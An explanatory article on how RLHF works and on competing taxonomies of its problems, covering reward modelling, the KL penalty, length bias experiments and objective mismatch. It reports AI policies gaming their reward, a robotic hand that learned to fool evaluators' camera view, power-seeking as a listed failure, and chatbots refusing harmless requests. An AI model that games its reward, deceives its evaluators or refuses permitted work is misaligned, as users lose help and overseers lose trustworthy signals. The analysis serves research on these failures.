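# Competing taxonomies of problems with reinforcement learning from human feedback

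## How RLHF works and how its problems can be sorted

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it when they cannot write down a rule for good output but people can recognize it when they see it. The method became widely known through ChatGPT and has since been used mainly to shape how language models answer questions. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly.

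Problems can arise at every step of RLHF. When Casper, Davies and colleagues surveyed them in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), they found little public work that organized them. Several taxonomies now exist, but they use different criteria, so the same failure can fall into quite different categories. Some group problems by training stage. Others group them by which measures have diverged, whether the objective or the learned goal was wrong, which component training exploits, or whose values the feedback reflects.

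### One prompt through training

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the recipe that OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. The recipe starts with a pretrained language model, which only continues text, so it may respond to a question by writing more questions. Developers fine-tune this model on roughly 10,000 example answers until it replies like an assistant, and the later steps build on the fine-tuned model.

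Suppose the prompt is "Does cooked rice keep in the freezer?" The starting model writes two responses. The first says in two sentences that rice keeps for about a month if it is frozen soon after cooking. The second gives the same advice in six paragraphs, with remarks on rice varieties and containers. A rater picks the second because it seems more thorough. The dataset records the prompt, both responses and which one the rater chose, but not the reason for the choice.

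Next comes the reward model, usually a copy of the starting model that outputs a single number, a score, instead of a next word. To connect scores with choices, developers assume that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. For a prompt *x* and responses *y*₁ and *y*₂, the probability that a rater prefers *y*₁ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

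where *r* is the score and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Only the difference counts: adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so a score by itself does not show that a response is good. Training then minimises, over all the pairs in the dataset, the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\big)$$

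If the reward model at first gives the long answer 0.2 and the short one 0.6, it assigns the rater's choice of the long answer a probability of σ(−0.4), about 0.40, and the loss is 0.91. Training widens the gap in favour of the chosen answer. When the long answer scores 0.9 and the short one 0.1, the probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. The gradient that widens the gap is proportional to one minus the predicted probability, so choices the model already predicts confidently have little effect, while surprising ones have much more. A rater's mistake can therefore change the model as much as an informative choice. Because the same parameters score every response, any feature the model has used to account for this choice, including length, also affects its scores on prompts that no rater has seen.

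In the last step the language model itself changes. Researchers call it the policy in this role: a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The policy writes responses to a set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, classically proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more probable. The objective is

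$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the starting model and 𝔼 stands for an average. The term with β is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's response probabilities move away from those of the starting model. The KL divergence inside it is the average of log π(*y*|*x*) − log π_ref(*y*|*x*) over responses that the policy writes. The penalty is largest for text that the starting model would almost never have written, such as gibberish that happens to score well, and is mild for ordinary padding. If training has made the six-paragraph answer four times as likely, the difference is log 4, about 1.39. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used a β of 0.04 in its standard runs. At that value,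 the penalty takes 0.055 off the reward, and a score advantage of 0.8 easily outweighs it.

No person looks at the answers during this step. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) see advantages in separating reward learning from policy training, because developers can test the reward model in isolation and train the policy on material that nobody has labelled. The separation also lets developers ask which part failed.

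### Reward hacking and distribution shift

Reward hacking means raising the score used in training in ways that fail to serve the intended goal or even damage it. Kaufmann and colleagues mention game-playing agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. For chatbots, Lambert describes wordy, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful than shorter ones, and answers that repeat rare tokens (words or pieces of words) because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores. With prolonged training, quality may improve and then decline while the score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimization. Bai and colleagues looked for this in 2022 by splitting a preference dataset in half and fitting a reward model to each half. They trained the policy on one model's scores and used the other model only as a check. By about 150,000 training samples, gains in the first model's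 scores had stopped carrying over to the second's.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it later handles. In RLHF it arises during training itself. The reward model learned from pairs of responses that earlier models wrote, and as the policy changes, its responses look less like those pairs, so the reward model's scores become less reliable. The KL penalty slows the drift, and developers can also collect fresh comparisons and repeat the training steps. Release brings another shift, since users ask things that the training prompts did not cover. Distribution shift often makes reward hacking easier, but hacking can also happen without it, since a reward model that overrates length may do so even on ordinary answers.

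### Where the reward comes from now

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward. With AI feedback, a language model makes the comparisons, often using written principles. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little bias, while AI data have little noise but are biased. AI feedback has not fully replaced human data, and he reports that leading laboratories treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

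For mathematics and code, developers increasingly use verifiable rewards, which come from a program that checks the result, for instance against a known solution. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that developers must still decide what to reward and by how much, since they may also care about style or length. Open-ended tasks have no such check, so some developers write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. An AI judge assesses each criterion and a formula combines the results into one number, so training depends heavily on the judge's quality. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes hybrids that add correctness checks to a reward model's score or pair program-based rules with an AI judge's preferences. The final training stage of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, combined verifiable rewards for reasoning problems with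 preference-based reward models for general use.

These mixtures make problems harder to sort. When an AI judge with a rubric supplies the reward directly, it replaces both the human rater and the reward model. Anyone using a taxonomy that separates rater problems from reward model problems then has to decide where the judge's errors belong.

### Why the category matters

Categorizing a problem involves guessing its cause, and that guess affects which fix people try. In 2023 several chat models refused harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a process on a Linux computer. The popular diagnosis was "too much RLHF", which suggests using less of it. Lambert thinks it is inaccurate to blame the training method. He points to the guidelines developers used to curate their data, and to deployment settings such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places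 before a conversation. He says the accepted remedy is to change the training data, which is a job for a different team from the one that tunes the algorithm.

Casper and colleagues label problems by the kind of solution they need. They call a problem tractable if better methods could reasonably address it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would require a method other than RLHF. Developers who accept that a problem is fundamental should add other safeguards instead of waiting for a better reward model.

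A symptom rarely shows which category a problem belongs to. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) assign a failure to a type only when there is evidence of its mechanism, and such evidence is often missing. Lambert writes that researchers do not yet know which training errors cause the familiar faults of chatbots. The reward model may be unable to represent people's preferences, it may have overfitted its data, or the policy's optimization may have gone wrong.

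### One overlong answer, three suspects

If a chatbot answers every small question in six paragraphs after training, the raters are an obvious possible cause. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) argues that human raters disproportionately favour longer outputs and that reward models learn this preference. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that annotators may link length with quality without noticing. According to Singhal and colleagues, earlier work instead largely dismissed the growth in length as an artifact of PPO, the algorithm used to train the policy.

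Singhal and colleagues tested the suspected causes by changing parts of the pipeline in turn. They used 7-billion-parameter models and three preference datasets: WebGPT, with human judgements of long answers; Stack, with upvotes on technical questions; and RLCD, with dialogues in which a prompting technique generates both the better and the worse response, so no rater chooses between them. Ordinary RLHF lengthened the average answer on all three datasets.

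| Dataset | Tokens before PPO | Tokens after PPO | Tokens with KL penalty tripled | Share of reward gain not due to length, standard PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 120 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 250 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 97 | 27% |

The last column compares only answers of similar length. On WebGPT, almost the whole improvement in reward came from longer answers. A stronger KL penalty nearly eliminated the growth in length on WebGPT, though it also lowered reward somewhat, and it had little effect on length in the other datasets. None of the tested changes to policy training brought answers back to their original length.

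Singhal and colleagues identify reward models as the dominant source of the length problem, and add that length biases in the preference data easily influence these models. On WebGPT, the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. Balancing the data to remove the advantage of longer answers lowered the correlation to −0.13, but it also lowered the model's accuracy in predicting preferences from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD, the same balancing lowered the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.62. Because the RLCD dataset had no human raters, this result is evidence against blaming raters alone.

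Reward models have also changed since 2023. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports how often five of them preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one on grade-school mathematics problems. The one built on DeBERTa, an older type of language model, did so 84% of the time when the correct solution was verbose and 50% when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise. One from the Allen Institute for AI, for example, preferred it 81% of the time when it was concise and 56% when it was verbose. At least on this task, reward models don't all favour length.

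### Four questions for each taxonomy

A taxonomy's sorting rule is the test that decides where a problem belongs. "By stage" is still ambiguous, because it could mean the stage at which a fault enters or the stage at which an intervention removes it. For example, a bias towards long answers might enter with the raters but disappear after a change to the reward model's loss. The two readings would then place the same chatbot's bias at different stages.

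A problem can fall into two categories. Singhal and colleagues, for example, trace one to both a fragile reward model and biased data. Such overlap may be accurate, but it leaves open who should act unless the taxonomy has some way of ranking causes.

Some problems have no obvious place in a list of training faults. A longer answer may be more informative, as Singhal and colleagues allow, but users disagree about how much detail they want. Evaluation, which comes after all three training steps, can also be at fault. When Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with one that depended on length alone, AI judges standing in for people preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, against 58% for ordinary RLHF. Some methods also lack a component that the categories presuppose. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024)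 studies the exploitation of length in a procedure that has no separate reward model.

The category a problem is placed in suggests how to fix it. Blaming the raters suggests new instructions or balanced data, blaming the reward model suggests correcting its scores, and blaming the policy suggests a stronger KL penalty or a length penalty. A fix can match its category and still work poorly. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that mitigations aimed at a single bias redirect the optimization pressure. In *One Bias After Another*, a correction for length raised the Allen Institute model's accuracy on verbose correct solutions from 56% to 76%, but lowered the DeBERTa model's from 84% to 47%. After the correction, the DeBERTa model's accuracy on concise correct solutions was 46%. It had probably relied mostly on length, and without it the model picked the right answer no more often than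 chance.

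## Sorting by stage: human feedback, reward model, policy

Casper and colleagues wanted to give industry developers a shared account of RLHF's problems and show researchers which questions were still open. Their taxonomy has one category for each step of training: human feedback, the reward model and the policy. A small fourth category covers problems that arise because the reward model and the policy depend on each other.

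An informal list of twenty problems had already circulated on AI safety forums in early 2023. It had one group for the reinforcement learning part of RLHF, another for the human feedback part, and others for faults that might disappear as models improve and for unknown behaviour in new situations. Its author doubted that this was the best arrangement. The reward model had no group of its own, so the complaint that it is only a stand-in for human judgement appeared under human feedback.

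### The 23 entries

The taxonomy has ten entries under human feedback, five under the reward model, six under the policy and two under joint training. Casper and colleagues mark 13 of them as tractable within RLHF and the other ten as fundamental.

| Stage | Group | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Evaluators with the wrong goals | Finding representative evaluators and getting good feedback from them; harmful biases and opinions; deliberate poisoning of the data | – |
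| Human feedback | Difficulty of oversight | Careless mistakes; evaluators who see only part of the situation | Tasks too hard for people to judge; evaluators who can be misled |
| Human feedback | Data quality | Biases from the way developers collect examples | Trade-off between cost and quality |
| Human feedback | Types of feedback | – | Trade-off between richness and efficiency |
| Reward model | Misspecification | – | One person's values are hard to express as a reward function; a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society |
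| Reward model | Misgeneralization and hacking | – | Poor generalization from correct labels; reward hacking |
| Reward model | Evaluation | Difficulty and cost of evaluating reward models | – |
| Policy | Robust reinforcement learning | Difficulty of optimizing policies; vulnerability to deliberate attacks | – |
| Policy | Misgeneralization | – | Poor performance after release despite correct rewards; power-seeking |
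| Policy | Distribution of outputs | Biases from the pretrained model; loss of variety (mode collapse) | – |
| Joint training | – | Distribution shift caused by the training itself; balancing efficiency against overfitting by the policy | – |

One entry covers evaluators who see only part of the situation. In one example, people judged a robotic hand from flat images of a three-dimensional scene, so they couldn't tell whether it was close to an object or merely in front of it. The hand learned to move into their line of sight instead of towards the object. This problem counts as tractable because developers could show evaluators more of the scene. Extra information helps less when the task is too hard. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people checked a model's summaries with unlimited time and still missed more than half of the critical errors.

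Mode collapse, one of the policy problems, is sometimes desirable. An assistant that is 90% sure the answer is "yes" should say "probably" every time, rather than saying "yes" nine times out of ten and "no" the tenth time. Variety matters more when people have preferences about a whole set of outputs, such as the balance of men and women in the stories a model writes.

The joint training problems come from a loop. If the reward model overrates a feature, the policy produces more of it, and the feature becomes common in the responses that evaluators compare in the next round. Features that the reward model underrates disappear from those responses, so evaluators have little chance to correct the mistake.

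### The rule behind the stages

Casper and colleagues describe reward model problems as cases in which it can be difficult to train a good reward model even from high-quality feedback, and policy problems as cases in which the policy can learn a poor solution even when the reward accurately reflects human evaluations. Both descriptions amount to testing whether a problem can still occur at a given stage when everything before that stage went well.

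By this test, attacks on a finished chatbot belong to the policy stage, since a model trained on perfect rewards can still fail when someone designs a prompt to break it. When a reward model learns an incidental feature of correctly labelled comparisons, the problem belongs to the reward model stage, because many scoring rules can fit the same data. The robotic hand belongs to the feedback stage, because its evaluators lacked the information to judge it.

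The test applies to kinds of problems, so it can show that reward models may go wrong even with good evaluators, but not that a particular chatbot's evaluators were good. To trace a chatbot's fault to a stage, developers would have to repair that stage, repeat the later ones and see whether the fault goes away. Researchers did part of this in the experiments on length by balancing the preference data, and the results differed between datasets. Without such an experiment, a developer can use the taxonomy only as a list of candidate causes.

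### When comparisons favour the worse option

Casper and colleagues give a small example of how hard it can be to name the stage at fault. An evaluator always recognizes that actions of type A are worth 1. With actions of type B, the evaluator recognizes a value of 10 in 40% of cases but overlooks it in the other 60%, judging those actions to be worth 0.

Suppose the evaluator compares an A with a B a hundred times. A wins 60 times and B wins 40 times. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the scores that best fit these choices satisfy

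$$\sigma(r_A - r_B) = 0.6, \qquad r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

so the reward model puts A ahead by about 0.41, and further comparisons of the same kind will not change that. Yet by the evaluator's own judgements B is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4 on average, four times as much as A. If B's value was really there every time and the evaluator simply missed it, B is worth 10.

Policy training turns this modest lead into a near certainty. The objective with a KL penalty has an exact solution, in which each response's starting probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward:

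$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the starting model is equally likely to choose A or B, the ideal trained policy chooses A over B with odds of 1.5 to the power 1/β. With the β of 0.04 from the length experiments, the odds are about 25,000 to one.

The problem can be blamed on the evaluator, who would choose B in all hundred comparisons if they noticed its value every time. Better training or more time might therefore solve it. But changing the question would also work, even with the same inattentive evaluator. If developers asked for a numerical rating of each action, B would score higher, averaging 4 to A's 1. Casper and colleagues point out, however, that people find it harder to put a number on quality than to compare two examples, that they use the scale inconsistently, and that the order of the examples influences them. Some researchers have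 tried a compromise in which people move a slider to show how strongly they prefer one option.

The loss function is a third possible source of the problem, because the Bradley-Terry model infers the strength of a preference from how often each option wins. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that an evaluator who sometimes errs can be more informative than a perfectly reliable one, because the model assumes people err more often when two options are close. In the example, however, the 60 to 40 split reflects how often the evaluator overlooks B's value, and the model treats it as a slight preference for A. A different loss wouldn't help by itself. If B were worth 1,000 whenever the evaluator recognized its value, the dataset would still contain 60 choices of A and 40 of B, and no loss function could recover the difference from those choices alone.

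Casper and colleagues place the example under human feedback, in the entry on the trade-off between richness and efficiency. This is reasonable because the information about B is lost when the evaluator's judgement is recorded only as a choice. But the same dataset could have come from two groups with different values, one made up of the 60% of people who prefer A and the other of the 40% who prefer B. The example would then belong under the reward model, in the entry on a diverse society. Someone who has only the recorded choices cannot tell which stage applies.

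### A survey arranged by component

Kaufmann and colleagues divide RLHF along similar lines, but they survey methods instead of problems, and they split the feedback stage in two. One part classifies types of feedback by features such as how many responses a person considers at once and whether a judgement applies to a whole episode or a single step. The other, on label collection, covers which questions to ask and what happens when people answer them. Evaluators get tired, for example, and the wording and order of questions affect their choices. Psychologists have also found that people often form preferences while answering, so a question can help create the preference it was supposed to measure.

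Reward model training comes next, starting with the assumed link between people's choices and the reward, and policy learning comes last. The possible causes of the problem in the A and B example therefore fall into three categories: the comparison format under feedback types, the evaluator's lapses under label collection, and the Bradley-Terry assumption under reward model training. Separating them makes it easier to see that a company could hire excellent evaluators and still ask them the wrong kind of question.

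A survey of methods can also discuss the same problem under each method that bears on it. Kaufmann and colleagues discuss overoptimization under reward model training, where they suggest collecting fresh comparisons often enough or combining several reward models. They discuss it again under policy learning, where the remedies are limits on how far the policy can move or how much reward it can pursue. In a list that includes each problem only once, overoptimization would have to go under one of these two stages.

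### Remedies and disclosures for each stage

The strongest practical argument for sorting by stage is that different people can work on different stages. Casper and colleagues also group their remedies by stage. To improve feedback, developers can give evaluators AI tools, ask for comments on specific parts of a response, supervise each step of a solution, or replace some judgements with demonstrations of the desired behaviour. At the reward model stage, they can score several objectives separately or train several reward models and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. In safety-critical situations, people can supply rewards directly. For the policy, developers can use human preferences during pretraining, so that there is less unwanted behaviour to train out later, or replace some of the reinforcement learning with supervised training on carefully chosen examples.

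These remedies can create new problems in the stage they are meant to improve. For example, in three sets of experiments that Casper and colleagues cite, people and AI systems disagreed in up to 10%, 22% and 46% of cases. Developers would also need a way to ensure that the AI giving the feedback had the right goals, which is the problem they wanted the feedback to solve.

Casper and colleagues also use the stages to organize what they propose companies disclose to the public or, where publication would be risky, to independent auditors. For human feedback, companies would describe how they chose and trained evaluators, how they selected examples, what type of feedback they used and how they checked its consistency. For the reward model, they would report the loss function, how it handles disagreement and how the model performed in tests. For the policy, they would report evaluations, including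 tests for dangerous capabilities such as deceiving people.

An auditor can use this list before anything goes wrong. Evaluators in several RLHF projects agreed with one another or with researchers only 63% to 77% of the time. A company that publishes its agreement rate but not its loss function hasn't disclosed whether training treats disagreement as random error, in which case the majority's preference wins, or as a real difference of opinion. An auditor would find it hard to detect which approach the company took from examples of the chatbot's output alone.

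Some items on the list don't apply to newer methods. For example, direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, so a company that uses it can report its loss function but has no separate reward model to test.

### Reward hacking needs two stages

Casper and colleagues place reward hacking under the reward model, because an imperfect score makes it possible. But an imperfect reward model does no harm until a policy is optimized against it. They cite experiments in which hacking became more likely as agents became more capable, so the damage a flawed reward does depends partly on the policy. The KL penalty, which discourages high-scoring gibberish, also belongs to policy training.

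The sorting rule doesn't settle which stage reward hacking belongs to. One reason to assign it to the reward model is that a perfect reward model would leave the policy no errors to exploit. But theoretical work suggests that unhackable rewards are very rare in complex environments, so developers have to rely partly on limiting the policy, even though the taxonomy places the problem in the reward model.

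A closely related problem appears under joint training. Developers must decide how often to collect fresh comparisons as the policy drifts. Collecting them too often wastes information in the existing comparisons, while waiting too long lets the policy exploit the reward model's errors. Casper and colleagues classify this problem as tractable and reward hacking as fundamental.

The two marks are compatible, since fresh comparisons can correct particular errors without preventing new ones. But a team that sees reward scores rise while quality falls could reasonably cite either entry, one as a reason to schedule more labelling and the other as a reason to add safeguards outside RLHF. The right response depends on whether the next round of comparisons restores quality, which the team can only learn by trying.

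### Biases that reward models inherit

Biases from the pretrained model are similarly hard to assign to a stage. Casper and colleagues list them under the policy, because the policy starts from the pretrained model and the KL penalty keeps it close to that model. But in their example, if confident language and correct answers go together in the pretrained model, the reward model will learn that confidence is good and reinforce it in the policy. By their rule this is a reward model problem, since the reward no longer reflects what people value. They also put a description of pretraining under human feedback in their list of disclosures.

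Recent experiments support the route through the reward model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied how much of a language model's leanings survive when developers turn it into a reward model. They asked ten leading open reward models, built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. In earlier work with this method, two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, had given different top answers, with the Gemma-based model preferring variations of "Love" and the Llama-based model preferring variations of "Freedom".

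To test whether this result held more broadly, Christian and colleagues used 54 versions of the question and a list of words that psychologists associate with agency (pursuing individual goals) or communion (forming and keeping relationships). Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever, whereas a reward model that simply gave high scores to certain words would have favoured them in both cases. The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the underlying language models assigned to the words, even before they were trained to follow instructions.

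Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, then levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. Experiments with different amounts of data suggested that overcoming the difference takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma ones did, and 100,000 comparisons did not close the gap between them and either the Llama or the Gemma models. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that team's method deliberately preserved parts of the original language model, so the result doesn't show that extra data had stopped helping.

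These experiments fit the sorting rule for the reward model stage unusually well, because the human feedback stayed the same while the reward models differed. They also affect the choice of remedy. In the formula for the trained policy, pretraining affects both π_ref, the starting probabilities, and *r*, the score of a reward model built on a pretrained model. Christian and colleagues conclude that work on the KL penalty addresses only half the problem. A developer might lower β to let the policy move further from the starting model, but a lower β gives more weight to the reward, including any bias the reward model inherited from pretraining.

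The evidence has limits. The main tests use one-word answers, although the researchers report that earlier experiments with longer answers showed similar patterns. The reward models they trained themselves had only two or three billion parameters. The experiments measure scores, so they don't show how strongly a chatbot trained on those scores would express the same values. Casper and colleagues had classed inherited bias as tractable, reasoning that developers could improve the pretrained model. That remedy still makes sense, but developers would also have to improve the pretrained model that the reward model came from.

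### Evaluation between and after the stages

Developers do not know the true reward, so they cannot compare the reward model with it. According to Casper and colleagues, they usually train a policy on the reward model and have people judge the policy's responses. A poor result might come from the reward model, the training algorithm, the design of the policy or the amount of computing power. A good result is ambiguous too, because the reward model was trained on people's approval, and the people judging the final responses may approve of the same mistakes again.

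Kaufmann and colleagues describe ways to compare two reward functions without training a policy. These measures ignore differences that don't affect how policies rank, such as doubling every reward, but they still need a trusted reference reward. There is also evidence that a reward model's quality depends on the policy it is used with. In one line of research, a reward model trained together with one policy could fail when used to train a new policy from scratch. A taxonomy that treats the reward model and policy as separate stages cannot easily express that a reward model may be good for one policy but not another.

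Public benchmarks now let developers test reward models separately from the policy, which removes some of the confusion between their faults. But a benchmark reveals only the faults that its questions cover. The reward models that Christian and colleagues examined were all among the leaders on one such benchmark, RewardBench, and performed similarly there despite their different values.

The taxonomy has no stage for evaluating the finished model. One policy entry covers models that perform poorly after release because they meet unfamiliar situations, but none covers users who want something different from what the evaluators preferred. None of the 23 entries in the whole taxonomy covers a badly chosen test, such as one that measures something different from what training rewarded. Casper and colleagues discuss audits and tests of the finished model, but as safeguards that complement RLHF.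 They also had to add a fourth heading to their list of disclosures, for safety measures that apply to the whole system, to include audits and monitoring after release.

### What the survey offers in reply

Casper and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. Their joint training category acknowledges that the reward model shapes the policy and that the policy's responses become the data for the next reward model. This partly answers the complaint that a strict sequence ignores feedback loops, but the category contains only two entries. Reward hacking and inherited bias also cross the boundary between stages, yet they remain under a single stage.

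They also criticize the simple picture of feedback that RLHF researchers usually assume. In that picture a single person 𝓗 with fixed values looks at an example *x* from the model and gives feedback *y*, with some random error ε:

$$x_i \sim \pi_\theta, \qquad y_i = f(\mathcal{H}, x_i, \epsilon_i)$$

In an appendix they propose a more realistic version:

$$y_i = f\big(v(\pi_\theta, x_i),\ \mathcal{H}_j^{\text{feedback}},\ c_i^{\text{feedback}}\big)$$

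The evaluator 𝓗_j is one of many possible people, *c* is the context in which that person gives feedback, and *v* determines what the person sees. There is no longer a random error, and feedback now varies with the person, the context and the available information. The examples may also come from conversations that people steer, instead of from the model alone.

This version makes the feedback stage much more useful for diagnosis. The robotic hand's problem lies in *v*, since the flat images hid the distance to the object. Fatigue is a problem with *c*, and an unrepresentative group of evaluators is a problem with the distribution from which 𝓗_j is drawn. In the A and B example, a developer could check whether the display concealed B's value or the evaluator failed to notice it. But the formula ends with the feedback *y*, so it doesn't separate the reward model's contribution to reward hacking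 from the policy's.

Their broadest reply is that many of the problems are not specific to RLHF. Game-playing systems that beat the best humans can lose badly to opponents designed to exploit them, so weakness against attacks is a general problem of learned policies. A problem's place in the taxonomy therefore shows where it affects RLHF, not necessarily that RLHF created it. This is a fair defence of sorting by stage, but it makes the label "fundamental" less informative. Casper and colleagues label the difficulty of representing a diverse society fundamental, then explain that it is a limitation of AI alignment in general. A developer who replaced RLHF with another method would still have to decide what to do when people disagree.

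## Sorting by mismatched objectives

The stage taxonomy has no entry for a badly chosen test, and it cannot easily express that a reward model may suit one policy but not another. Sorting by objective mismatch covers both problems because it groups problems by the connections between measures rather than by component. Developers tune the reward model to one measure and the policy to another, and the finished model is then judged on a third, by users or with benchmarks. Everyone involved assumes that success on one measure carries over to the next, and a problem is classified under the connection where that assumption fails.

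### A term from robot control

The idea comes from model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent such as a robot learns to predict the effects of its actions and then plans with those predictions. A dynamics model learns to predict the next state *s*′ from the current state *s* and the action *a*. A controller then uses the dynamics model to choose actions that should earn a high reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, wrote these as two separate problems:

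$$\text{prediction: } \max_{\theta} \sum_{i} \log p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i) \qquad\quad \text{control: } \max_{a_t,\ldots,a_{t+T}} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{t+T} r(s_i, a_i)\Big]$$

The reward *r* appears only in the control problem. When the dynamics model is trained, an error that makes the robot fall over counts no more than an equally large error that makes no difference to the task.

Lambert and colleagues compared accuracy and reward for 1,000 dynamics models of cartpole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole, and 2,400 of half cheetah, a simulated runner. More accurate models tended to yield more reward when accuracy was measured on data from expert runs, but there was no clear trend when it was measured on data from the whole range of possible states.

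Another experiment tested whether a model's reward could fall without its predictions becoming less accurate. It started with a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176, close to expert level, and searched for changes to the model's last layer that would have this effect. That layer holds only about 1% of the model's parameters, but changing it reduced the reward to 98 while slightly improving accuracy on the validation data. This shows that an accurate model can lead to poor control, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model.

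Their remedy gave more weight to training data near the best route through the task. It helped the cartpole controller learn from less data, but it required knowing that route in advance. Other remedies followed, and *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys them and proposes a taxonomy of solutions. Many of them don't transfer to RLHF, because a robot's environment provides a true reward that exposes a bad dynamics model, and a chatbot has no such environment.

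### The three links in RLHF

*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) applies the idea of objective mismatch to RLHF. In robot control, one link can fail, between the dynamics model and the controller. RLHF has three such links, one between each pair of reward model training, policy training and evaluation, because evaluation has its own measures.

One link is between the reward model and the policy. Developers measure the reward model by how often it agrees with human choices held out of its training, and the policy by the average reward its responses receive. They assume that a reward model which predicts choices well is also a good training target, and that a policy is improving as long as its reward rises. Lambert and Calandra consider this link by far the most engineering-heavy of the three, and therefore the one where progress is most likely. They also criticize the common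 practice among developers of large models of using extra computing power to find stable training runs in which the reward keeps increasing, because this makes a mismatch more likely.

The link between the reward model and evaluation is the relationship between how often the reward model agrees with raters' choices and how well the finished model does with users or on benchmarks. The assumption is that raters' choices represent what the model will be used for. Reward models usually agree with held-out choices only 60% to 75% of the time, and Lambert and Calandra suggest studying where the remaining disagreement comes from. They call this link central to solving objective mismatch and stress how developers collect preference data.

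The last link is between the policy and evaluation. Developers expect the reward during training and the test results to rise together. Lambert and Calandra think this link contributes least to objective mismatch but is where it is easiest to see, since a developer can plot the two curves and look for the point where they separate.

A mismatch can become visible at one link and originate at another. Suppose raters reward caution and a chatbot starts refusing harmless requests. The training reward rises while users' ratings fall, so the developer first notices a gap between the policy and evaluation. The mismatch originates between the reward model and evaluation, because the policy did what the reward model encouraged, but raters and users wanted different things. A better training algorithm could therefore make the refusals more frequent.

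Lambert and Calandra recommend separating the links by changing one part of the process while holding the others fixed. For example, someone studying which rewards make training stable should keep the same evaluation throughout. Tracing a fault to a single stage takes similar experiments, but here the result applies to a pair of parts, because the same reward model may pass with one policy or test and fail with another.

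Objective mismatch is a very broad category. Lambert and Calandra also apply it to chatbots that need prompts such as "take a deep breath" to perform at their best. They note that pretraining has a mismatch too, because it rewards predicting single tokens while tests assess whole answers. Almost any disappointing result of training on a proxy could count as objective mismatch, so the label is informative only when writers also specify which link is mismatched.

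### Equal accuracy, unequal training

The link between reward model and policy can fail even when the reward model makes no ranking errors. For example, two reward models might score the same good and bad responses, one at 0.51 and 0.49 and the other at 1 and 0. Both rank the good response higher, so both are 100% accurate on this pair.

Let the policy choose the good response with probability *p* = σ(θ), where θ is a single adjustable number. The expected reward *J* and its gradient are

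$$J = p\,r_{\text{good}} + (1-p)\,r_{\text{bad}}, \qquad \frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)\,(r_{\text{good}} - r_{\text{bad}})$$

If the policy starts at even odds, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25. The gradient is then 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005 with the first reward model and 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 with the second, which is fifty times as large. As a result, each training step with the first reward model barely changes the policy.

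The narrow and wide scores also lead to different final policies. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the starting odds by e^(Δ*r*/β), where Δ*r* is the difference between the two responses' scores. At a β of 0.1, the odds in favour of the good response are about 1.2 to one (e^0.2) with the narrow scores and about 22,000 to one (e^10) with the wide ones.

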